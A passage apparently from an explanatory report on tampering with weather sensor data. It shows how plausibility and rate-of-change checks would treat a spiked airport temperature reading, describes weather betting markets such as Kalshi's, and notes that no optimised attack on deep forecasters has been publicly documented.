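A simple plausibility check might have let the reading through. In the earlier data assimilation example, the typical error is 1 °C for the background and 2 °C for a thermometer, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 °C. A rule that rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the background would accept anything up to 6.7 °C above the background. A limit on how fast the temperature may change would be more likely to catch a jump of 5 °C in 12 minutes. One such reading would have little effect on a weather model, because many other instruments observe the same area. But pilots and air traffic controllers use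 the airport's data directly for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway.

The money at stake is growing. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in climate and weather markets on Kalshi, a rival platform, is on pace to reach $1.1 billion a year, by Kalshi's own figures. Kalshi will settle some of these bets with data from The Weather Company. How much this deters tampering depends on how many instruments contribute to each published value.

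The bets in the Paris case depended on the sensor reading itself, not on a forecast, so whoever caused the spikes did not need to attack a model or optimise a perturbation. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an optimised attack on a deep forecaster operating in weather, electricity, traffic or finance. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, since a subtle one would look like an ordinary bad forecast. But someone who can reach a sensor often has a simpler way to profit from it than attacking a forecaster.
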